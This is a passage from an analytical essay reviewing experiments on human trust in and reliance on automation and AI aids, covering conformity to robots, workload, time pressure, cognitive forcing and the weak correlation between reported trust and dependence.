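People who had seen more failures bid less, but the average bid fell by only six cents, while the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, and may have doubted that they could do it well. Such doubts would lower all the bids in roughly the same proportion, so they cannot explain why the bids were so close together. Ten attempts are limited evidence, though, and participants may reasonably have given some weight to their existing views of AI. In Lee and See's terms, their resolution was poor, but they were not gullible, since every group bid less than the tool's record would have justified.

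A person also needs to know where a system fails. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complicated ones, but the difference was only about a cent and could have been due to chance.

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether people can learn where a translation system fails. They gave 45 people short recordings in French, each with a machine translation into English and a question about the contents. Participants decided which sentences, if any, a professional should retranslate before a computer program answered the question. Each retranslation reduced the points they could win, and they lost points if they missed a mistake that led to a wrong answer.

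People with good or moderate French became better at choosing over the course of 16 questions, mainly because they learned to notice obvious signs such as incomplete sentences. People with only basic French, who most need a translator and are most exposed to its mistakes, showed little or no improvement. But to avoid the penalty, they asked for more new translations than they needed instead of simply accepting what the machine gave them.

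Their caution contrasts with Schwartz's confidence. The participants could not tell which sentences were wrong, but they knew from the rules of the game that some would be. They also had an easy way to get help. Han and colleagues had chosen 11 of the 16 passages because translation mistakes in them led to wrong answers, so the participants had more reason to be careful than most users of translation software.

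Everyday experience may not teach people much if they rarely find out whether the answers they got were right. Someone who has asked a chatbot 1,000 questions and checked three of the answers has had very little practice at judging it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who looked for information with a chatbot, those who were more familiar with chatbots were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, as were those who trusted it more.

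Professional training does not necessarily solve this problem. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI aid suggested it, and 40% when the aid was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the aid than without it, but their confidence did not depend on whether its suggestion was right.

### Not wanting to differ from the robots

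A person may also follow advice that she believes is wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. People who answered alone were right 99% of the time, but those who answered after a group of actors had all chosen the same wrong line gave that wrong answer 37% of the time.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. In informational conformity, a person thinks the others are probably right. In normative conformity, she does not want to stand out or displease them. Informational conformity is at least close to trust, because it involves expecting the others to know the answer. Normative conformity requires no such expectation, since a person can repeat what the group says even when she is certain the group is wrong.

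People may not feel social pressure from machines. *Children conform, adults resist* (2018) reports a version of Asch's experiment in which adults conformed to other people but resisted a group of robots. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) thought that adults had resisted in experiments like this because the right answer was too obvious. People who are confident in their answer and doubt the robots have little reason to change their minds.

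They therefore chose a game with no obvious answer. Thirty people each played with three snowman-shaped robots about 15 centimetres tall. In every round, the players saw a word and six whimsical pictures, and chose the picture that matched the word best. All participants could then change their choice, but only half of them first saw how many players had chosen each picture, without names. At the end of each round, everyone learned the correct answer and saw all the players' final choices. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots disagreed with the participant.

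In those six rounds, people who could see the robots' choices switched to them in 26 of 90 cases (28.9%). Those who could not see them switched to the same picture 5.6% of the time, so the robots clearly had an effect.

Most of the evidence suggests that people switched because they thought the robots might be right. Of those who saw the robots' choices, 69% said they changed their answers because the robots were intelligent or a majority was likely to be right, and none mentioned peer pressure. One said, "I wasn't sure and they all seemed sure". For the word "control", every participant chose a hand holding a tornado, and nobody switched when the robots disagreed. After people had switched and lost, they switched in only 29% of the next such rounds, compared with 55% after they had switched and won, though these two percentages come from a small number of cases.

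Participants in the drone task kept deferring to a robot that gave random answers, whereas many players in this game stopped relying on the robots after one bad result. The difference may be largely because the players learned the correct answer after every round.

There were also signs of pressure. People who saw the robots' choices rated the pressure they had felt to change their answers at 2.73 on average, compared with 1.6 in the other group, and those who reported more pressure had switched more often. (The paper describes the scale as running from 1 for "agree" to 5 for "disagree", presumably by mistake, since that would reverse the result.) People may also find it easier to tell a researcher that the robots seemed clever than to admit that three toy robots had embarrassed them.

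A later experiment by some of the same researchers tried to separate the two motives. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2021) had 63 people play a similar game and varied what they learned about the robots' choices. People who received more information about those choices switched more often, which the researchers interpret as informational conformity. People who knew they were in a minority switched more often than those who didn't know. They also reported more pressure, and people who reported more pressure switched more. The researchers interpret this as normative conformity and conclude that robots can cause both kinds.

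The evidence for normative conformity is suggestive but not decisive. Someone who learns that three other players agreed on another picture may feel uncomfortable, but if each player is right more often than not, their agreement is also a good reason to think she has made a mistake. One participant in the 2018 experiment remarked that the majority is usually correct. The reports of pressure support the researchers' interpretation, although a person who has just changed her answer may describe the experience as pressure even if she was persuaded.

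Believing in majorities also differs somewhat from trusting robots. The participant who went with the majority might have followed any three players who agreed, and might have ignored a single robot.

A single robot adviser's manner seems to put little social pressure on people to agree with it. In the second drone experiment, participants who worked with a humanoid robot that spoke, made facial expressions and thanked them for changing their minds changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements. Those who worked with a plain machine that gave its answers in a text box did so in 65.1%. If participants had mainly been afraid of offending the robot, they should have found it much easier to disagree with the text box. In the first experiment, whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no clear difference.

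At work, the pressure is more likely to come from other people. A nurse may accept a recommendation that she thinks is wrong because her hospital requires a written explanation for every refusal, or because a senior colleague chose the system and is proud of it. She feels no social pressure from the machine itself, so an experiment in which the only other players are robots would not detect her reason for following it.

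## Following from mental overload

When accepting a system's recommendations is the easiest thing to do, a heavier workload can make people follow the system more often without any change in their trust. A nurse with one patient and a free half hour can compare a recommendation with the patient's notes. If she has twelve patients and a ringing phone, she may click "accept" on the same recommendation because she has no attention to spare for checking it, even though she thinks no better of the system and nobody is pressing her to agree with it.

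This can happen because the nurse decides she can't spare the time or attention to check, or because it never occurs to her that there is anything to check.

### Saving effort and failing to notice

Suppose a clerk has 10 minutes to sort scanned forms and earns a fixed sum for each one she sorts correctly. Accepting the computer's label takes 3 seconds, and the label is right 70% of the time. Reading the form herself takes 12 seconds, and she is right 90% of the time.

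| Forms waiting | Correct if she accepts every label | Correct if she reads every form |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 36 |
| 200 | 140 | 45 |

With 40 forms she should read them all, but with 200 she only has time to read 50, so she does much better by accepting the labels. Under the earlier decision rule, a bigger pile makes it harder for her to do the work herself but doesn't change her opinion of the computer.

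*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment with a similar choice. Participants working under a time limit saw distorted pictures, each labeled by an AI, and could either accept the label or go to another screen and pick from 16 categories themselves.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh effort in this way. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. If following an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, a busy person has little reason to read it.

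Failing to notice is different because the person never makes a choice. A pilot who is busy with the radio may not look at an engine gauge that an automated system monitors. If the system misses a fault, she misses it too. Unlike the clerk, who could say afterwards which forms she hadn't read, the pilot could not list the faults she missed.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, describes attention as central both to poor monitoring of automation and to mistakes made on its advice. Both experts and beginners have these problems, and simple practice does not cure poor monitoring. More time would help the clerk, but it might not help a pilot who doesn't know she should be looking.

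### Early experiments on workload

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an early experiment on people's failure to notice what automation misses. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any the routine missed, and it did miss some.

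The automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching its failures. But when monitoring the system was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

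Having several tasks therefore seems to have been necessary for the poor monitoring but not sufficient, since people with the changing routine were just as busy and caught more failures. Perhaps a constant routine gave people an expectation that they no longer felt they needed to update, which is at least close to trust. But a routine's reliability could be constant and low, so a high opinion of the routine does not obviously explain why everyone who stopped looking did so.

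Biros, Daly and Gunsch reported in 2004 that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002), a master's thesis that Biros supervised, appears to describe the same experiment. Forty Air Force graduate students and cadets directed aircraft in a simulated battle while a computer recommended moves. They could accept one recommendation with a single click, or several at once from a menu. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and careful positioning.

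Half the participants read a briefing saying that an enemy attack on the computer system had left its recommendations in doubt. Within each half, some participants handled about two and a half times as many aircraft as the others. Each of the four groups had ten people, who rated their trust at the end.

| Briefing | Workload | Average trust (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
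| No attack | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| No attack | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Attack | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Attack | High | 3.38 | 62% |

Of the two groups that read about the attack, the busier one accepted 20 percentage points more of the recommendations, although its trust was, if anything, slightly lower. Daly suggests that these participants gave up slow manual targeting to keep a sense of control over the battle, which sounds like a deliberate choice to save effort. Workload made almost no difference in the other two groups, perhaps because they were already accepting more than four in five recommendations.

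This is good evidence that people can follow a system more without trusting it more, though the groups were small. It is not evidence that they made more mistakes. Daly could not tamper with the simulator, so the recommendations were as good after the supposed attack as before it.

### The Army aviators

More than twenty years later, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory studied the same question with experienced pilots. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, asked 17 Army aviators to do four tasks at once on a computer: track a moving target, monitor gauges, handle communications and manage resources. The aviators averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, and each completed four trials of about five minutes.

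Automation was available for every task. A pilot could switch it on whenever she liked, and a prompt appeared if her performance on a task fell below a certain level. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in a 12-item checklist about their trust in this system. They also rated their workload on a sliding scale several times during each trial.

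Neither kind of trust predicted how much the aviators used the automation. The table gives the p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually want it to be below .05.

| | General trust | Current trust |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the automation on | above .48 | above .48 |
| Switching it on without a prompt | .738 | .990 |
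| Switching it on after a prompt | .716 | .386 |

Workload predicted whether aviators accepted a prompt (p < .001). Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. A more cautious statistical test, meant for outcomes that vary little, gave a p-value of .036.

Aviators' use of the automation also depended on the task. Out of 68 trials, they switched it on unprompted in 59 for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only about 25 each for communications and monitoring. Ranes and colleagues point out that resource management and tracking demand continuous attention, so aviators had more to gain by handing them over. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable made no detectable difference to how much they used it.

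The high p-value for trust means that Ranes and colleagues did not detect a relationship, and with 17 people they could have missed a real one. In a group of that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study this small would detect it only about one time in six. The researchers observed each aviator several times, which makes their analysis more sensitive than a simple correlation, but they measured general trust only once per person.

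The workload result is stronger, but it has more than one explanation. The aviators rated their own workload, and prompts appeared only when they were doing badly. An aviator who is falling behind will probably say that she is busy, but she has also just learned that she isn't coping, so she may accept the prompt because she has lost confidence in herself. Ranes and colleagues varied the order of easier and harder stretches and found no clear effect on use. They did not compare aviators who were busy throughout with aviators who had little to do.

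Aviators who used the automation more performed better but didn't rate their workload any lower. Ranes and colleagues suspect that these aviators kept watching the automation. They may still have used it to save effort. If the busiest aviators used it most, the relief it gave them could have been offset by their heavier workload.

### Less time to decide

Researchers can control how much time people have more easily than how busy they feel. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance on AI, cites seven papers as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. The paper treats this effect as settled enough to test the measure against. If the measure works, people who have one hour for a programming task should score higher than people who have four.

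Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe earlier findings on time pressure as mixed. In some experiments people relied more on automation when time was short, but Rieger and Manzey observed less reliance. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

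A common way to measure the influence of advice is to ask how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50% and she settles on 40%, she has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people generally move about 30% of the way towards advice. Using a statistical model based on the same idea, they found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that it counted for more when time was short.

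The experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, which was partly sensible because their unaided estimates were worse when they had to hurry. In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate seemed to turn a correct first answer into an incorrect one. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

The two-week gap makes these figures hard to interpret. Even without advice, an expert may give different answers when looking at the same image twice, so some of the 7% might have changed their minds anyway. However, this variation does not easily explain why experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when time was short.

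*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar pattern among people who used an automated system to help them decide whether faces matched. They relied on the system more when they had less time, but the researchers could not confirm that they also accepted more of its errors. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 31% from their first answer to their final one under low time pressure, and by about 45% under medium or high pressure. The system made only two errors at each level of time pressure, so the experiment was unlikely to show whether that difference was real.

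A hurried person may also ignore advice, because reading a recommendation and comparing it with one's own view takes effort. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an algorithm's advice when it was harder to process. So the effect of overload should depend on which option is easier. Being busy will probably make a doctor accept a diagnosis that a program has already filled in, since she must delete it to disagree, but skip advice that she has to open in a separate window.

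### Answering before seeing the advice

If people follow wrong advice because they haven't thought about the problem, one remedy is to make them think first. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing. The system may delay its advice, show it only on request, or require people to give their own answer before seeing it.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), some people saw an AI's advice at once and others saw it only after giving their own answer. Those who saw it at once were quicker but overrelied on it more, both with and without time pressure. Under time pressure, the two groups were about equally accurate.

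Forcing people to think can frustrate them and doesn't always work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which the forcing measures that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Too much disruption can also add to mental load, which doesn't help people who are already overloaded. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They were least successful with people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

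More surprisingly, Spillner and colleagues found in March 2026 that answering before seeing the AI's prediction increased overreliance. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used grades and background information to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 students and wrong about four. Half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the other half had to make their own first.

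Having participants answer first multiplied their odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6, but the order had no overall effect on how much they said they trusted the AI.

People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI, but relied on it about as much as everyone else. Across all participants, reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often they agreed with the AI, and the same correlation with the switch rate among those who answered first. People who saw explanations reported more trust if they had answered first (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.09), but without explanations the order made little difference.

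It is unclear why answering first would make people more willing to accept a wrong prediction. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's prediction. These people may also have discovered how hard the case was. Their first answers were right 67% of the time and the AI's predictions 73%, so someone who was unsure had a fair reason to switch.

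The conflict with the 2023 experiment may be partly explained by differences in how much participants needed a prompt to think. Participants who saw the AI's prediction immediately took almost 14 minutes on average to finish the study, compared with about 16 for those who answered first, so most of them were probably not just clicking "accept". If they were already thinking about each student, making them answer first could do little to make them more thoughtful. Spillner and colleagues also gave no bonus for correct answers and told nobody which answers were right until the end, so a doctor with a real patient might behave differently.

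### Whether a busy person's trust also changes

So far, the argument has assumed that trust stays the same while workload rises. In several experiments it did not, although the direction varied.

In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) used a flight simulation much like the Army aviators'. An alarm that was right 70% of the time helped people watch a set of gauges while they steered and managed fuel. When steering became harder, people spent less time looking at the gauges, and their trust in the alarm's performance fell from about 44 to 42 out of 60. The fall came entirely from people whom the researchers had told to give steering a lower priority. Sato and colleagues suggest that people who were busy steering saw too little of the alarm's behaviour to judge it properly.

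The same people showed no clear change in trust on a second questionnaire, the checklist that Ranes and colleagues later gave to the aviators. This checklist may therefore miss small changes in what people think of a system's performance.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that the stakes matter. In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) told half of 40 participants that they would have to stay longer if they performed badly. Harder steering tended to raise this group's trust in the alarm, from about 45 to 48 out of 60, and to lower the other group's from 46 to 43. The evidence for each change alone was weak, but the evidence that the groups differed was stronger. Participants rated their workload about the same whether steering was easy or hard, so workload may not have caused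 either change.

Other results point to lower trust or no effect. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, in *In Automation We Trust?*, had 126 students choose a safe route for a military convoy after a computerised map and an intelligence officer gave conflicting advice. Students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. But the researchers did not vary the workload, and students may have found the task demanding because they distrusted the map and had to work out the route themselves. Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, found that the number of interruptions affected people's response times but not their trust in the automation.

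If a heavier workload lowers people's trust in automation but they still follow it more, greater trust can't be the reason. If a heavier workload raises trust when the stakes are high, as the 2019 experiment hints, trust might explain some of the extra following in a cockpit or a hospital. People who have to depend on a system may also persuade themselves that it is good, like the pet owners who wanted another day in the jungle.

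Trust could also matter in a simpler way, because overloaded people need to hand over some of their work but may hand it only to a system they trust. Daly's results fit this idea. Among the busy participants, those who had no reason to doubt the computer accepted 84% of its recommendations, while those who had read about the attack accepted 62%. Workload reduced the briefing's effect but did not eliminate it.

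The pilots' results could fit it too. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have considered both 70% and 90% reliability good enough. If nearly all of them trusted the automation enough to hand over a job, small differences in trust would not have affected who did so, and the decision would have depended on how badly each pilot needed help.

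## Whether people who report more trust rely more

Seventeen aviators are too few to settle whether trust and reliance are correlated, but many other researchers have measured both. If trust is an attitude that leads to reliance, people who report more trust should generally rely more. A mismatch would be weaker evidence against the other views. Someone who counts following the automation as trust can say the questionnaire measured trust badly when ratings and reliance don't match, and on Nguyen's account trust need not show in a rating.

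In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, and they concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

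### What the average covers

The first chapter of Patton's dissertation, an earlier version of the review, reports an average correlation of 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in dependence. (The chapter's discussion gives 0.13, which makes no practical difference.) With a correlation of 0.15, the person who reported more trust would also be the one who relied more in about 55% of randomly chosen pairs of participants, compared with 50% by chance.

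The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from Muir and Moray's study of six people. In a group that small, a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 1 could easily produce 0.71. The average also mixes different behaviours, because Patton counted both agreeing with an aid and turning it on as dependence.

Patton found only 14 papers with suitable figures and left out many others because they did not report enough data. The missing correlations may well be lower than the published ones. One paper in the review reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance on an alarm's silence, but gave no figure for the nonsignificant correlation between trust and compliance with the alarm's warnings.

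Patton also averaged the correlations between trust and how much people watched the automation. After excluding a study in which people clicked for extra information instead of glancing at a display, Patton found that people who trusted the automation more tended to watch it less (average correlation −0.31). Patton suggests that eye movements may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but that average comes from three correlations in two studies, with 41 people in total.

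The comparison of better and worse automation gives the attitude view more support, because trust and dependence rose together. But Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues report that the effect on trust was more than twice as large as the effect on dependence. A designer who saw only the trust ratings would therefore expect an improvement in the automation to change people's behaviour more than it does. Trust ratings were a similarly poor guide to checking in the pet-feeding experiment.

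### Following without more trust

In some experiments, people's behaviour changed but their reported trust did not. Holland and colleagues showed people patterns of blue and orange squares, mixed 51 to 49, and asked which colour had more squares. After answering, participants saw an aid's answer and could switch to it. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials.

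Holland and colleagues analysed 80 people in two groups, one whose aid was improving and one whose aid was getting worse. Reported trust stayed flat in both groups. With each block of 50 trials, the switch rate rose by about two percentage points in the first group and fell by about three in the second. Neither trend was statistically significant alone (p = .15 and p = .05), but the pattern over time differed clearly between the groups (p < .001). Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust.

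It is odd that people follow a better aid more without thinking it is any better, especially as they seem to have had little feedback on their performance. A possible explanation is that people are more often wrong when a better aid disagrees with them. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70% of the time, and she is surer of her right answers than of her wrong ones. When the aid disagrees, she gives up 30% of her right answers and 50% of her wrong ones. She would then give way to a better aid in more of their disagreements, even if her opinion of the aid stayed the same.

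| Aid's accuracy | Disagreements in which her first answer was wrong | Disagreements in which she switches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

The perfect aid contradicts her only when she is wrong, which is when she tends to be unsure. Her switch rate is 14 points higher with this aid, similar to the change of roughly 10 to 15 points in the real participants' rates over the whole experiment. She is invented, but people in the drone experiments had the same tendency.

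If so, the participants relied more on the better aid because its advice contradicted their weakest guesses. The attitude view has always allowed for self-confidence to affect reliance.

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, reported in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. They found that trust fell as an aid became less reliable, but it also fell when an aid's reliability improved from 50% to 100%. When reliability started at 70%, trust rose as the aid improved. They conclude that people have difficulty regaining trust after using a poor system. A trust rating taken late in an experiment may therefore partly reflect how the aid performed at the beginning.

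In *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?* (Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2021), 156 participants trusted an algorithm's incorrect advice less than its correct advice, but still moved their answers towards the incorrect advice. The clinicians in Choudhury's study did much the same.

A person who trusts some advice less may still trust it a little and move a little towards it, so this result is less paradoxical than it sounds. It would count against the attitude view if people who trusted the advice less moved just as far as people who trusted it more. Another result in the same experiment suggests that trust and reliance are linked. Telling people how accurate the system was increased both among those who received incorrect advice and decreased both among those who received correct advice.

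People will also follow an adviser they rate very poorly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with them. Afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

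| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Average rating (1 to 7) | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

The groups come in the same order on both measures, as the attitude view predicts. But most students in the last group took the chatbot's advice on the fifth question after it had been wrong on all four earlier ones. Average confidence on the fifth question was only 21% across the groups, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have changed their answers by chance. On the fourth question, which students had felt confident about, only 35% of those who disagreed with the same chatbot took its advice. The questions differed in other ways too, but self-doubt probably helps explain why students followed the chatbot more after its record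 had got worse.

Pal and colleagues found that the computer science students who doubted AI but used it heavily trusted teaching assistants but seldom consulted them, for fear of looking incompetent. One thought that teaching assistants knew the subject, but said, "I don't want to bother them". These students therefore made less use of the source they trusted more. The interviews offer a plausible reason for this mismatch but weaker evidence of its size, because the students described their own habits and nobody counted how often they asked for help.

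The earlier decision rule can easily include embarrassment as a drawback of asking. A student may think that the teaching assistant is right 95% of the time and the chatbot 75%, and still ask the chatbot because she minds a wrong answer less than an awkward conversation.

Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, tracked people's eyes to see whether they looked ahead to where a hand was pointing. People looked ahead for a human hand and a humanoid robot hand, but not for a robot's gripper, although all three pointed with the same reliability. Trust ratings were not directly associated with whether people used the cues. However, looking where a finger points is a habit people acquire as infants and takes almost no effort, so people may do it even when they would not let whoever is pointing make a decision for them.

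### Evidence for a link

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report a correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance, much higher than the review's average. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict on whether it was true. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research, and they rated their trust at the end. Those who reported more trust used the verdict more often. They also used the AI's explanations more and the underlying evidence less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

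The paper's overall correlation between trust and use of the verdict is positive, but the correlation is negative in each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Combining groups can turn negative correlations into a positive one only if the groups have very different averages, and these groups did not differ significantly in trust or use of the verdict. If the group correlations were reported with the wrong sign, they would average about 0.29, which would not fully resolve the conflict. The participants' comments make a positive relationship more believable than a negative one, but its size is uncertain.

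*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors (Sun, 2026), also reports the figure of 0.425 but labels the trust measure "subjective reliance". Readers who see both versions might mistake them for two separate findings.

Pharmer and colleagues found even higher correlations among students who steered ships with an aid. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45 in their first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 for students who saw how confident the aid was and 0.67 for those who did not. Pharmer and colleagues call the relationship weak because trust explained less than half of the variation in compliance. That is a demanding standard, and all three correlations are far above 0.15.

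The students each made 40 decisions and saw a score after every attempt, so they could readily form an opinion of the aid and act on it. But the questionnaire item after the trust rating asked whether they had followed the aid's advice, so some may have based their trust rating on what they remembered doing.

The link between trust and reliance can look even closer when people rate their own reliance. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people who supervised an automated system rated how much they trusted it and how much they had relied on it, and the typical reliance rating rose steadily with trust. This is weaker evidence than a count of how often people relied on the system, because someone who tends to choose high numbers will choose them for both questions. The reliance ratings also varied more among people with low trust. The paper attributes this to uncertainty about how to answer, but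 people who distrust a system may also differ in how much they need it.

Whether reported trust predicts reliance may depend on the kind of trust researchers ask about, since a person may find a chatbot warm without expecting its answers to be right. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made a decision before and after talking to a chatbot. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance, and the effect was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = .04).

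### Why a real link can look weak

Measurement error lowers correlations. If someone rates her trust as six today and would have said five tomorrow for no particular reason, part of her rating is noise. Statisticians call the share of the differences in scores that reflects real differences between people the measure's reliability. To avoid confusion with the reliability of an aid, "consistency" will do here. A standard formula gives the correlation that researchers can expect to see:

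observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust measure × consistency of reliance measure)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.50, the trust measure has a consistency of 0.80 and the reliance measure has a consistency of 0.50. The observed correlation will be about

0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 0.32

A true correlation that accounts for 25% of the variation now seems to account for only 10%.

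A consistency of 0.50 is plausible for a measure of behaviour because many experiments record only a few relevant decisions per person. Suppose people follow an aid half the time on average, and their individual tendencies have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone who tends to follow it 70% of the time will sometimes refuse it twice in a row. Even with the same true correlation and the same trust measure, the observed correlation depends heavily on the number of decisions recorded per person.

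| Decisions per person | Consistency of the reliance measure | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Measuring agreement adds another kind of error because some agreement is coincidence, as Raees and Papangelis point out. Trust measures also have problems because trust questionnaires can measure two different things, as Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*.

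However, noise in the measures is not enough to reconcile the weak correlation with the attitude view. If the measures in Patton's review had consistencies of 0.80 and 0.50, the average correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of about 0.24. For the true correlation to be 0.50, both measures would need a consistency of about 0.30, which would make them nearly useless.

Noise also doesn't easily explain why better automation raised trust twice as much as dependence. Researchers usually measure such effects relative to the spread of the scores, and a noisier measure has a wider spread, so noise makes an effect look smaller. With the same two consistencies, an improvement that affected trust and dependence equally would seem to affect trust only about 1.3 times as much.

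Correlations are also low because researchers often ask a general question and then observe a particular decision. For example, a man who says he trusts technology may still refuse to let a car park itself next to a wall. Patton describes Hoff and Bashir's distinction between a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, their trust in a given situation, and the trust they have learned from using a particular system. Researchers specified which kind they had measured in only a few of the experiments in the review.

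Some researchers ask about both general and current trust. Ranes and colleagues did so and found no link between trust and use. But even their ratings of current trust covered a whole trial, and an aviator might trust the system to track a target but not to handle the radio.

The third reason is that differences between people can hide changes within each person. Suppose three people use a poor aid and then a better one, and rate their trust in each aid out of ten.

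| | Trust in the poor aid | Advice followed | Trust in the better aid | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 70% | 6 | 85% |
| Ben | 5 | 60% | 7 | 75% |
| Cleo | 6 | 50% | 8 | 65% |

All three trust the better aid more and follow it more. But with either aid, Cleo reports the most trust and follows the least advice. She may be better at the task than the others and need less help, or she may tend to give high ratings. A researcher who gave everybody the same aid would find a perfect negative correlation between trust and reliance, and might conclude that trust makes people rely less.

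Something like this may have happened with Lee and Moray's plant operators. Patton lists three correlations for them, each across 18 people, and all three are slightly negative. Yet trust and self-confidence together helped to predict each operator's behaviour from trial to trial.

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 drivers each take two drives in a simulator, where they could watch videos while the car drove. The first drive was in sunshine. On the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly within its lane, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove. They reported less trust on the second drive, took over the controls more often and watched the road more.

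The three changes fit the attitude view, but lower trust may not have caused the other two. Heavy rain is a reason to watch the road whatever a driver thinks of the automation. In a third drive, the car swerved badly into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust fell at once and recovered gradually. Drivers started watching the road more as soon as the swerving began and went back to their videos as soon as it ended, even though they still trusted the car less than before.

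### Trust as a go-between

Patton cites three studies in which trust mediated the effect of an aid's reliability on what people did, as the attitude view predicts. Two are by Chancey and colleagues. The third, by Hussein and colleagues, studied people supervising swarms of robots.

These findings can be true even if the correlation across people is low. Suppose that raising an aid's accuracy from 60% to 90% increases trust by two points and following by 15 percentage points. Among people with the same aid, each extra point of trust goes with five more percentage points of following. The part of the effect that passes through trust is

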